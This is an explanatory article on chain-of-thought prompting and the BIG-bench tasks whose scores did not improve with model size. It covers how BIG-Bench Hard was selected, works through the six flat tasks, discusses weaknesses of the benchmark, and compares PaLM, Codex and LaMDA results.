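# Chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-bench tasks that did not improve with model size

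## How models of different sizes are compared, and what a flat curve is

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, to write intermediate steps before its answer, usually by showing it a few worked examples that contain such steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested LaMDA, a Google model, on a toy problem. A coin starts heads up, two people in turn flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to answer whether it is still heads up. When LaMDA had to answer at once, it was right 49.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it wrote out steps first, it was right 99.6% of the time on the same questions. (Two co-authors wrote their own versions of the worked steps and got 77.5% and 71.4%, so the wording matters too.) The team made up the coin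 problem, but a similar contrast turned up in BIG-bench, a public collection of over 200 tasks. On some of those tasks, models of every size had done no better than guessing. A model that scores at chance level under one prompt can get nearly everything right under another, so it is hard to say what a chance-level score measures.

### Size, and the models in these tests

Two common measures of a model's size are its number of parameters and its training computation. Parameters are the adjustable values inside the network that training sets. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which also depends on how much text the model went through, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), lists both measures for the main models of the time. Its computation totals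 work out at about six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 8.6 billion | 132 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ |
| LaMDA | 69 billion | 292 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10²² |
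| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A scaling curve plots task score against parameter count or training computation, with one point per model. The choice hardly matters for PaLM, because Google trained all three sizes on the same amount of text, so the two measures grow in step. Between LaMDA's two largest versions, however, the parameters double while the computation grows more than four and a half times, so a jump in score there could come from the larger network or the longer training. PaLM's curve has only three points, with each model about eight times the size of the one before.

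PaLM is the newest and largest of these models. Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), describes a general-purpose network whose training text included web pages, books, conversations and about 5% computer code. *LaMDA* (2022) describes an earlier Google model for conversation, trained on public dialogue as well as ordinary web documents. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

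OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on human feedback so that it would follow instructions, and named the result InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. This complicates the curve labelled "GPT-3" in the chain-of-thought paper, because Wei and colleagues drew it from four models on OpenAI's commercial service, which they said "presumably" matched InstructGPT at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest of the four, text-davinci-002, was developed from a different model than the others. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) and CRFM's *Models*, a list from a Stanford research centre, both trace it to code-davinci-002, which was trained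 on a great deal of program code. A jump at the last point of the curve may therefore be partly due to training on code, and not only to size.

The Codex model in these tests is code-davinci-002. The original Codex, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), was a set of GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters with extra training on code from GitHub. The later version was trained on both natural language and billions of lines of code. OpenAI did not publish its size, but *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) compares how well Codex and the largest GPT-3 predict text. Codex does better on Python programs and worse on English prose, which suggests that the two models have roughly the same capacity. Because the tests include only one Codex model, its results can be used to compare two prompts, but not to show that performance on a task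 stayed flat as models grew.

Model families also differ in more than size. PaLM at 62 billion parameters took slightly less computation to train than GPT-3 at 175 billion. In their survey of emergence, Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which this PaLM model beats chance but the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models do not. They suspect that PaLM had better training text, and that splitting numbers into single digits may also have helped, but testing every difference properly would have been too expensive.

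### Two prompts for one word problem

All of these comparisons use few-shot prompting, which Brown and colleagues made popular with GPT-3. The tester puts a few solved examples into the input, followed by a new question, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters do not change.

In answer-only prompting, which many papers call standard or direct prompting, each example has a question and its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the working between them. The best-known illustration, from Wei and colleagues, is a pair of primary-school problems, shortened here.

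| | Answer-only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | He starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. Answer: 11 |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? | The same |
| What the model writes | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9 (right) |

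The tester changes only the example answer, but this has two effects. The model now has an example of the kind of answer to give, and it does more computation before producing its final answer. The network produces each token with one forward pass, a run from the input through a fixed stack of layers (96 in the largest GPT-3). An immediate answer takes one or a few passes, while a written solution takes dozens, and each pass can use the text generated so far, including the 3 apples left over from the subtraction.

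### Chance, exact match and human raters

Free-form questions are usually scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the final answer agrees with the answer key. Good reasoning with a slip at the end scores zero, as does an answer in the wrong format. Format failures are surprisingly common in small models. Wei and colleagues noticed that these models often repeated themselves or rambled without reaching an answer that the scorer could read.

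Chance level is the score that blind guessing would get. It is 50% on a yes-or-no question, 25% with four options, and close to zero when the answer can be any number. When a task has fixed options, the tester can also score a model without having it write an answer. Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to each option, usually after correcting for length, and took the highest as its choice. This procedure always selects one of the options, so a model that knows nothing should score near chance. A model that writes freely can score below chance because its answer may not be one of the options. On sports understanding, a BIG-bench task about whether a sentence on sport is plausible, two of OpenAI's smaller models scored 0.0% with answer-only prompts in the chain-of-thought tests. Guessing between the two permitted answers would almost never score that low, so the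 most likely explanation is that the models did not produce either one.

BIG-bench also compares model scores with human scores. A team of human raters did the tasks, with permission to search the internet, and the organisers recorded their average and best results. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a short article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures for one task, multiple-choice questions on Hindu mythology. Chance was 25%, the average rater got about 61%, the best model about 76% and the best rater 100%. Scoring better than the average human rater is therefore meaningful, but it doesn't show expert-level performance, and how hard it is depends on what the raters knew or could look up.

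### BIG-bench and its flat tasks

Researchers at 132 institutions contributed to BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark). They wanted tasks that people could understand, that current models had not solved and that a model could not solve by memorising the internet. The tasks vary widely. One asks for the chess move that gives checkmate, another asks which film a row of emojis represents, and another has the model play a part in a mock trial. The organisers tested various sizes of GPT-3, PaLM and BIG-G, a family of Google models, on the benchmark.

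Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM's average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, and that the largest PaLM, with five examples in the prompt, did better than the average person. An average can rise even when scores on some of the tasks stay flat.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", a survey by Wei and colleagues, sorts 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with model size. Two of the coauthors did the sorting by hand. On some tasks, scores rose smoothly with size. On others, scores stayed near chance up to some size and then climbed well above chance. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A task was flat if no model of any size did better than chance. The sorting took some judgement, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because "near chance" has no fixed cutoff.

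A level line is not enough to make a task flat. On Boolean expressions, a task about combinations of true and false, scores showed no relation to model size but were above chance, so the survey does not count it as flat. The chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues uses the term more loosely. It gives GSM8K, a set of school word problems from outside BIG-bench, as an example of a flat curve, although PaLM's answer-only score rose from 4.9% to 9.6% to 17.9% as the model grew. Chance on GSM8K is near zero, so these scores show slow progress from a low base. A strictly flat task shows no progress, at least as measured by the score.

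### What a flat curve could mean

A flat curve may mean that the models cannot do the task. This is easy to believe for part of BIG-bench. Wei and colleagues found flat curves on 8 of the 13 tasks with the keyword "visual reasoning", which models trained only on text are poorly equipped to do. But later models may be able to do a task that the tested models cannot. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of word meaning outside BIG-bench. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 stayed at chance on this test at every size. Brown and colleagues thought the architecture might be to blame and suggested a network that reads in both directions, but Google later got above chance with PaLM at 540 billion parameters without such a change.

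A flat curve may also mean that the models can do the task but the prompt failed to show it. Prompts can change scores a lot. In one earlier experiment that Wei and colleagues cite, reordering the examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on a standard classification test from 54.3% to 93.4%. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors could not write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third co-author, they would have concluded that the model could not do the task. This is why they describe answer-only results as "a lower bound" on what a model can do.

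Models may also improve with size without their scores rising. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of one in ten thousand and a larger one gives it one in a hundred. Both will nearly always write something else and score zero on exact match. But cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, falls from 9.2 to 4.6. Wei and colleagues measured this loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA was near chance until it became large, and on all six the loss fell while the score stayed flat. These were emergent tasks, so the same may not be true of tasks whose scores never rose. A lower loss also doesn't always mean that a model can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, the probabilities of the right and wrong options separated only at around the size where accuracy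 began to rise sharply.

The coin problem fits more than one of these accounts. LaMDA's score of 49.0% could be due to bad prompting, since another prompt yielded 99.6%. But the better prompt also had LaMDA write down how many times the coin was flipped before answering, so the model may have been able to solve the problem only by writing out steps. (The largest PaLM solved it without any steps.) The better prompt was also not enough by itself. With the same worked examples, LaMDA models of 420 million, 8 billion and 68 billion parameters scored 49.6% (no better than guessing), 55.5% and 83.2%.

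## Which BIG-bench tasks stayed flat, and how BIG-Bench Hard was chosen

The fullest record of which BIG-bench tasks stayed flat is an appendix to the survey of emergence by Wei and colleagues, which lists all 210 tasks by category. It classes 45 tasks as flat, 58 as improving smoothly with size, and 67 as emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. The other 40 include 27 on which the models beat chance but size made no clear difference, 5 on which larger models did worse, and 8 that had too few questions, incomplete results or other irregularities.

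The two co-authors who sorted the tasks report that they agreed with confidence on every task they called emergent, but they make no such claim for the flat ones. They had no fixed cutoff, so they could reasonably have labeled a yes-or-no task on which the best model got 54% as either flat or not flat.

The list of flat tasks also depends on which models existed. Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* gives the model at which each emergent task first rose above chance. For 25 of the 67 tasks, that model was the largest PaLM. If Google had stopped at 62 billion parameters, the list would have had 70 tasks.

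At least one task on the flat list, "tense", looks doubtful even for 2022. It asks the model to put a sentence into a different tense. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes tests of InstructGPT on 21 BIG-bench tasks, with a written instruction and no worked examples. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a human expert, the model scored 84 on tense without writing out any steps. On three other tasks from the flat list, it scored between −12 and 13 with instructions written by people. Both the model and the prompt differed from those used for the survey, so it is hard to say which explains the different result on tense.

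Wei and colleagues classified the tasks by the keywords that contributors had attached to them. Visual reasoning had the largest share of flat tasks, the 8 out of 13 mentioned earlier. The share was also large for "non-language", "repeated interaction", "context length", "computer code" and "multi-step". The flat tasks included sudoku, checkmate in one move, twenty questions, program synthesis, classifying small photographs encoded as text, and a task in the Indian language Kannada. These are hard for different reasons. Written steps might help with a sudoku, but it is harder to see how they would help with classifying a photograph.

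### The selection rules

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 BIG-bench tasks that Suzgun and colleagues picked out later in 2022. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the rules. Suzgun and colleagues dropped a task if

- it had more than three subtasks,
- it had fewer than 103 examples (presumably so that 100 were left after three went into the prompt),
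- it had no scores from human raters,
- its scoring used neither multiple choice nor exact match, or
- the best model so far had beaten the average human rater.

The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Big-Bench Hard* reports that 85 tasks remained after the rule on human raters, 78 after the rule on scoring and 36 after the comparison with the average rater. It also describes a final step that Schaeffer and colleagues leave out. Suzgun and colleagues reviewed the 36 tasks by hand and removed 13 that needed very specialised knowledge, took impractically long to solve, were ambiguous or did not suit chain-of-thought prompting.

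None of these rules depends on how scores change with model size. The comparison with human raters uses the best model score, and scores on a task can improve steadily with size and still end up below the average person's. The 23 tasks fall into a mix of the survey's categories.

| Scores as models grew | BIG-bench tasks | In BBH | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 4 | date understanding, object counting, penguins in a table, reasoning about colored objects |
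| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 3 | logical deduction, sports understanding, word sorting |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 6 | causal judgement, disambiguation QA, geometric shapes, hyperbaton, snarks, temporal sequences |
| Flat | 45 | 6 | formal fallacies, multistep arithmetic, navigate, salient translation error detection, tracking shuffled objects, web of lies |
| Above chance, unrelated to size | 27 | 3 | Boolean expressions, Dyck languages, ruin names |
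| Fell | 5 | 1 | movie recommendation |
| Could not be placed | 8 | 0 | |
| Total | 210 | 23 | |

Performance improved with model size on 13 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) under answer-only prompting. The share of flat tasks is only slightly larger in BBH (26%) than in BIG-bench as a whole (21%). The research group Epoch AI describes BBH as tasks on which earlier large models did poorly "despite scaling trends", which is easy to misread as meaning that performance on these tasks stayed flat.

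The categories are also specific to the models of 2022. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted curves of score against parameter count for 4,395 openly available models on 19 of the BBH tasks. Size explained the most variation in score on ruin names (52%), which Wei and colleagues had classed as unrelated to size, and the least on web of lies (12%), which they had classed as flat.

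### Where the other flat tasks went

Thirty-nine of the 45 flat tasks are not in BBH. Hardly any of them can have been excluded because a model beat the average human rater, since a model that scores no better than chance could do that only if the raters were guessing too. Most must have been excluded because of their format or after manual inspection.

The paper on prompt engineering gives an idea of how this works, since it filtered BIG-bench with rules modelled on those of BBH and named every task it dropped. Its rules, which were stricter in places, allowed no subtasks, required at least 150 examples and kept only tasks stored as a plain file of questions and answers. Of the 45 flat tasks, 32 fail these rules: 14 because they are not plain question files, 11 because they have subtasks, and 7 because they have too few examples, no human scores or an unsuitable metric. BBH kept web of lies,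 multistep arithmetic and shuffled objects, which are among the 32, so its rules must have been more lenient, but the pattern is probably similar. Interactive games and programming exercises tend to fail such filters whether or not they improve with model size.

This limits what we can learn from BBH about flat curves in general. Its six flat tasks are short text puzzles with answers that a program can check, and they remained after an inspection that removed tasks unsuited to written steps. If chain-of-thought prompting helps on these six, that is some evidence about similar puzzles, but very little about the chess, vision and programming tasks that make up much of the flat list.

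### The six flat tasks

| Task | What the question asks | Possible answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | Whether the last person in a chain of claims tells the truth | 2 | 50% |
| Navigate | Whether a list of moves leads back to the start | 2 | 50% |
| Formal fallacies | Whether an argument is deductively valid | 2 | 50% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Who holds what after a series of swaps | 3, 5 or 7 | 33%, 20% or 14% |
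| Salient translation error detection | What kind of mistake an English translation of a German sentence contains | 6 | 17% |
| Multistep arithmetic | The value of an expression with nested brackets | any number | about 0% |

Kearns reprints an item about five people from the web of lies task. Each person after Fidel makes a claim about the previous person, and the question is whether Raymond tells the truth.

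| Statement | What follows |
|---|---|
| Fidel tells the truth | Fidel is truthful |
| Jerry says Fidel tells the truth | Jerry is truthful |
| Vina says Jerry tells the truth | Vina is truthful |
| Millicent says Vina lies | Millicent is lying |
| Raymond says Millicent lies | Raymond is truthful |

The answer is yes. To find it, a solver only has to keep track of whether the current person is truthful while moving down the chain. *LiveBench* (2024), a later benchmark with a harder version of the task, treats each statement as a function applied to the result of the one before. The value *t*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* is truthful and 0 if person *i* lies. Then *t*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ₋₁ if person *i* says that the previous person tells the truth, and *t*ᵢ = 1 − *t*ᵢ₋₁ if person *i* says that the previous person lies.

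Each "lies" flips the value and each "tells the truth" leaves it unchanged, so this is equivalent to the coin problem. A solver can ignore the names and the order of the statements and count how often "lies" occurs, which is quicker than following the chain link by link. The last person is truthful if the count is even. "Lies" occurs twice in both Raymond's item and an item in *Critical Thinking* (2025), which starts with Ka, who tells the truth, and ends with Fletcher, who must therefore be truthful too.

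Tracking shuffled objects has no shortcut that simple. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 paper that uses the task, describes a group of people who each hold one object, then swap objects in pairs, with as many swaps as there are people. In Kearns's example, Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one, and the question is what Bob holds at the end.

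| | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yellow | blue | pink |
| Claire and Alice swap | pink | blue | yellow |
| Alice and Bob swap | blue | pink | yellow |
| Claire and Bob swap | blue | yellow | pink |

Bob ends up with the yellow ball. The order matters here, because if Alice and Bob had swapped first, Bob would have finished with the blue one. The state is also larger than in web of lies. Three balls can be arranged in 6 ways, five in 120 and seven in 5,040. A solver who reads the question first can work backwards from Bob and remember only one name at a time. Bob's last ball came from Claire, who got it from Alice, who started with yellow. The solver still has to follow the swaps in sequence.

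Navigate requires tracking a walker's position and direction to decide whether the walker returns to the start. In one item, the walker turns left, turns around and turns left again, which makes a full circle, and then takes 7, 2, 4 and 8 steps. The walker ends up 21 steps from the start, so the answer is no. In multistep arithmetic, the intermediate results are the values of the bracketed expressions. One example from the BBH prompts reduces to −41 times −3, which is 123, and a model that gets either bracket wrong will almost certainly give the wrong final answer.

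Formal fallacies is less like following a procedure. In one item, Lesley is a close friend of Fernando, and anyone who is a close friend of Fernando or a schoolmate of Lowell is a great-grandfather of Leroy. It follows that Lesley is a great-grandfather of Leroy, and the solver has to judge the form of the argument without being put off by its odd content. In salient translation error detection, the solver compares two sentences and decides whether, for example, a name, a number or a negation is wrong. This takes some German and careful reading, but the solver does not have to keep track of a changing state. So the six flat tasks do not all involve long serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, and an explanation that fits shuffled objects may not fit the translation task.

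### Weaknesses of the set as a test

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which replaces each of the 23 BBH tasks with a harder one, criticises BBH because many of its tasks have few possible answers. Eight tasks have only two, including three of the six flat tasks, and five more have at most five.

A flat curve is hard to tell from a slowly rising one when scores are close to chance. If a model can solve a fraction *k* of the questions on a two-answer task and guesses on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a model that can solve one question in ten will get about 55%. Most BBH tasks have at most 250 questions, and on 250 questions guessing alone scores between about 44% and 56% in 19 cases out of 20. A single score therefore can't distinguish such a small ability from guessing. Slightly raised scores from several models in a row would be stronger evidence, but PaLM's curve has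 only three points.

Some tasks can also be solved in ways their designers probably did not intend. Geometric shapes gives the drawing commands for a figure in SVG, a text format for graphics, and asks what the figure is. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* points out that three "L" commands (each draws a straight line) mean a triangle, so the model can count letters and ignore the coordinates. The item Kearns prints has eight "L" commands, and its answer is an octagon. This seems to contradict Epoch AI's statement that the problems "are crafted to avoid shortcuts". Geometric shapes is one of the tasks on which only the largest PaLM beat chance, and the model may have done so without using any geometry. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also criticises the old tasks for having short inputs and needing few steps, which makes them a weak test of long reasoning.

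Wrong answer keys seem to be a smaller problem, at least among the questions that have been checked carefully. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several strong models 200 questions from each of three BIG-bench tasks (object counting, logical deduction and navigate) and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 9 questions from one task as badly written and none from the other two. The true number of bad questions could be higher, since this method misses a bad question if every model's answer matches the key.

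A high score from a model trained after the BIG-bench tasks went online may partly reflect memorization. BIG-bench files contain a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and keep them out of training data, but *LiveBench* reports concerns that some tasks leaked into GPT-4's training data.

Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the worked examples that come with BBH for three tasks, all of them flat. In multistep arithmetic, −41 turns into −61 halfway through, although the final answer is still the correct 123. In navigate, a walker who should be back at (0, 0) is placed at (0, 7). In web of lies, the error is only a misspelt name. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections, but the published 2022 scores came from prompts that still contained them.

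## What step-by-step prompting did for PaLM and Codex

Two studies from 2022 compare answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts on the same models. In January, Wei and colleagues published the chain-of-thought paper, which covers school arithmetic, common-sense questions, two toy problems and two BIG-bench tasks. In October, Suzgun and colleagues tested the method on all 23 BBH tasks.

### The first results, January 2022

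For the arithmetic tests, one author wrote out the steps for eight word problems, without trying different wordings to see which scored best. The team put these eight examples before every question in four collections of word problems, and used four other examples for a fifth collection, of multiple-choice algebra. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each question got one answer. The team tested LaMDA, PaLM, Codex, the GPT-3 series and UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters.

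LaMDA's results on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take more than one operation to solve, show the clearest contrast between a flat curve and a steep one. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Prompt | 420 million | 2 billion | 8 billion | 68 billion | 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| With steps | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 32.4 | 44.9 |

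Making LaMDA more than 300 times larger barely changed its answer-only score on MultiArith. With steps, the three smallest models did worse than they had without them, but the two largest scored much higher, at 32.4% and 44.9%. The largest LaMDA could already do most single-operation arithmetic. On SingleOp, a set of problems that need only one operation, it got 73.2% right when answering immediately and 76.2% with steps. Its trouble with MultiArith was therefore mostly in combining operations when it had to answer immediately.

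Answer-only scores did not stay flat for every model family. The largest PaLM got 42.2% on MultiArith without writing any steps, so LaMDA's results alone could be misleading about answer-only prompting. The next table shows PaLM's scores by size, with Codex for comparison. Each cell gives the answer-only score, then the score with steps.

| Task | PaLM 8 billion | PaLM 62 billion | PaLM 540 billion | Codex |
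|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 4.2 → 15.8 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 44.0 → 96.2 |
| GSM8K | 4.9 → 4.1 | 9.6 → 29.9 | 17.9 → 56.9 | 19.7 → 63.1 |
| Sports understanding | 55.1 → 75.2 | 72.1 → 93.6 | 80.5 → 95.4 | 71.7 → 98.5 |
| Date understanding | 12.9 → 13.1 | 29.8 → 44.7 | 49.0 → 65.3 | 49.0 → 64.8 |

PaLM's answer-only scores on GSM8K were low but rose with model size, and its scores rose much more steeply with step-by-step prompting. Lucky guesses probably explain very little of this improvement. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them. They warn that models reach the right answer through wrong reasoning much more often on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

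With answer-only prompting, PaLM's accuracy also barely rose with model size on one of the toy problems, in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). The three PaLM models, from smallest to largest, scored 2.6%, 6.8% and 7.6%. With step-by-step prompting, they scored 18%, 85% and 99%, rounded down. The examples in the prompt all used two-word names, so the team also tried longer ones. Answer-only prompting failed on these. With step-by-step prompting, the models scored 0.0%, 59.6% and 94.8% on three-word names, so the larger models had learned a procedure they could apply to longer names than those in the examples.

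Sports understanding and date understanding are the two BIG-bench tasks in the paper. They came without training questions, so the team used the first ten questions of each as examples and tested the models on the rest. Neither task was flat in the survey of emergence by Wei and colleagues. The largest PaLM answered 80.5% of the sports questions correctly without steps, and with steps it beat the 84% scored by a sports enthusiast working without aids. LaMDA's sports results look more like a flat curve turning steep. From the smallest model to the largest, its scores were 50.0%, 49.3%, 50.0%, 55.2% and 59.5% when it answered at once, and 49.7%, 57.5%, 52.1%, 77.5% and 85.8% with steps. On date understanding, the models had to write out a date, so guessing would score almost nothing. Steps added about 15 points there for Codex and the two larger PaLM models.

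Wei and colleagues conclude from results like these that step-by-step prompting helps most when a task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve is relatively flat. The last condition partly reflects room for improvement. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on SingleOp with both prompts, so no prompt could have raised its score by more than 5.9 points.

### How large a model has to be

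Wei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting improves scores only in models of around 100 billion parameters and lowers them in most models below 10 billion. In the GPT-3 series, for example, it lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's scores on all five arithmetic datasets but raised the 175-billion-parameter model's MultiArith score from 33.8% to 91.7%.

Step-by-step prompting raised the scores of the smallest PaLM model, which has 8 billion parameters, by 20 points on sports understanding and 12 on MultiArith. It made no difference on date understanding and lowered the GSM8K score by a point. At 62 billion parameters, PaLM gained on all four tasks. So the size at which step-by-step prompting begins to help depends on the task and the model family.

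The tasks probably differ because some need fewer and easier steps. One sports question asks whether it is plausible that João Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. The model has to recall that Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship is in American football, then compare the two. A GSM8K problem can take several steps in a row, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong.

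To see which errors a larger model corrects, the team manually sorted 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Twenty showed a misunderstanding of the problem, 18 left out a step, and 7 had other faults, such as made-up facts or repetition. The largest PaLM solved a substantial share of the problems in each group.

| Problem | PaLM 62 billion | PaLM 540 billion |
|---|---|---|
| How many 6-inch pieces can Tracy cut from 4 feet of wire? | 4 × 6 = 24 (misunderstood) | 4 × 12 = 48 inches, and 48 / 6 = 8 |
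| Four schools each send two teams of 5 players, and a coach for each team. How many people is that? | 40 players + 4 coaches = 44 (step left out) | 10 players + 2 coaches = 12 per school, and 4 × 12 = 48 |

This analysis is biased because it starts from the smaller model's failures. Almost any second model would get some of them right, and the team did not count problems that the smaller PaLM solved and the larger one missed. The overall GSM8K scores avoid this bias. The smaller model missed 70.1% of the questions, and the larger one scored 27 points higher, so it must have solved at least 38% of the questions the smaller one missed. The improvement is real, but the 45 cases are too few to show which kinds of errors a larger model fixes best.

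Weak arithmetic was another obstacle for smaller models. Wei and colleagues used a Python program to recalculate the equations that the models wrote in their steps. On MAWPS, the collection that includes MultiArith, this raised UL2's score from 19.1% to 42.7%, because UL2 had often set up the right equation but miscalculated the answer. The largest PaLM model barely improved, from 93.3% to 93.5%.

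The threshold of 100 billion parameters applies to the models of 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Their prompts contained no worked examples, only an instruction either to reason step by step or to give just the answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9% to 85% for Llama and from 20% to 90% for Qwen. For PaLM with 8 billion parameters, accuracy had fallen from 4.9% to 4.1%. Since the models are about the same size, the difference must come from how developers trained them. Newer training data probably contains far more written-out solutions, and it may also contain questions like those in the test.

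Step-by-step prompting could even make performance rise with model size on tasks where it had fallen. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the 11 winning tasks, adding a 1-billion-parameter version to the usual three sizes. In the runs below, both prompts contained the same single example, one with its reasoning steps and one without.

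| Task | Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | Answer-only | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| | With steps | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| Into the Unknown | Answer-only | 52.2 | 50.8 | 28.4 | 47.5 |
| | With steps | 47.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 83.4 |

Negation QA consists of questions that contain a "not". The team suspects that the middle-sized models were good enough to answer each question as if the "not" weren't there, and so got it wrong, while the smallest models were only guessing. With step-by-step prompting, the dip in performance at 62 billion parameters disappeared. The same happened on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging bets by their odds rather than their outcome.

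Step-by-step prompting sometimes lowered scores. On a task about rounding to significant figures, it cut the largest PaLM's score from 72.8% to 32.5%. On another task, Redefine, scores with steps also rise with model size, but mostly because steps lowered the smallest model's score from 69.3% to 47.8%. That drop may be partly due to the scoring, because the team compared the probabilities of the given options under answer-only prompts but used exact match for answers with steps.

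### BIG-Bench Hard, October 2022

Suzgun and colleagues wrote three worked examples for each BBH task and tested the largest PaLM, InstructGPT and Codex models. The 23 tasks have 6,511 questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. When the models wrote out steps, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, according to Synced's news article about the study, *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*. All three models improved by at least ten points.

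These counts are coarse, since barely beating the raters on a task counts as much as solving it completely, and a task is easier to win when the raters' average is low. The earlier models that had lost to the raters on these tasks included GPT-3 and PaLM but not Codex, so Codex could have won some tasks without step-by-step prompting. Only 6 of the 23 tasks were flat, so at least 11 of Codex's 17 wins came on tasks where some earlier model had already scored above chance.

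Web of lies is the clearest case of a BIG-bench task on which PaLM improved with size only when prompted to work in steps. PaLM scored about 50%, which is chance, at every size with answer-only prompts, but with step-by-step prompts its score rose from about 45% for the smallest model to about 100% for the largest. A score of 45% is within the range of guessing, so the steps probably didn't help the smallest model. *LiveBench* also dates near-perfect scores on web of lies to October 2022. On the coin problem, which has the same structure, PaLM had scored 74.4%, 96.8% and 100.0% with steps in the January tests. The coin questions involved only two people, which may be why the smallest model could already solve some.

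PaLM's average over all of BBH is harder to determine. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) report 44.8 for the largest PaLM with step-by-step prompting but do not explain how they averaged the tasks. Elsewhere they plot BIG-bench results on a scale where 0 is roughly chance. If the 44.8 is on that scale, it is not a percentage of correct answers.

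### Codex's lead and training on code

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the Codex part of the BBH study in 2023, as a baseline for an experiment with deliberately illogical examples. Their scores closely matched the published ones under both prompts on all 23 tasks except word sorting. They had corrected mistakes in the worked examples for three of the flat tasks, so those mistakes can't have made much difference to Codex's scores.

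They also found that Codex nearly always gave an answer under both prompts. The gains therefore came from more of its answers being right when it wrote out steps, not from fixing the format failures that were common in small models.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex's high average came from large improvements on the algorithmic tasks, while on the language tasks it improved only a little or got worse. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) describes about half of the BBH tasks as algorithmic, meaning they can be solved by extracting the facts with simple rules and then running an algorithm. Web of lies, navigate, shuffled objects and multistep arithmetic are clearly algorithmic.

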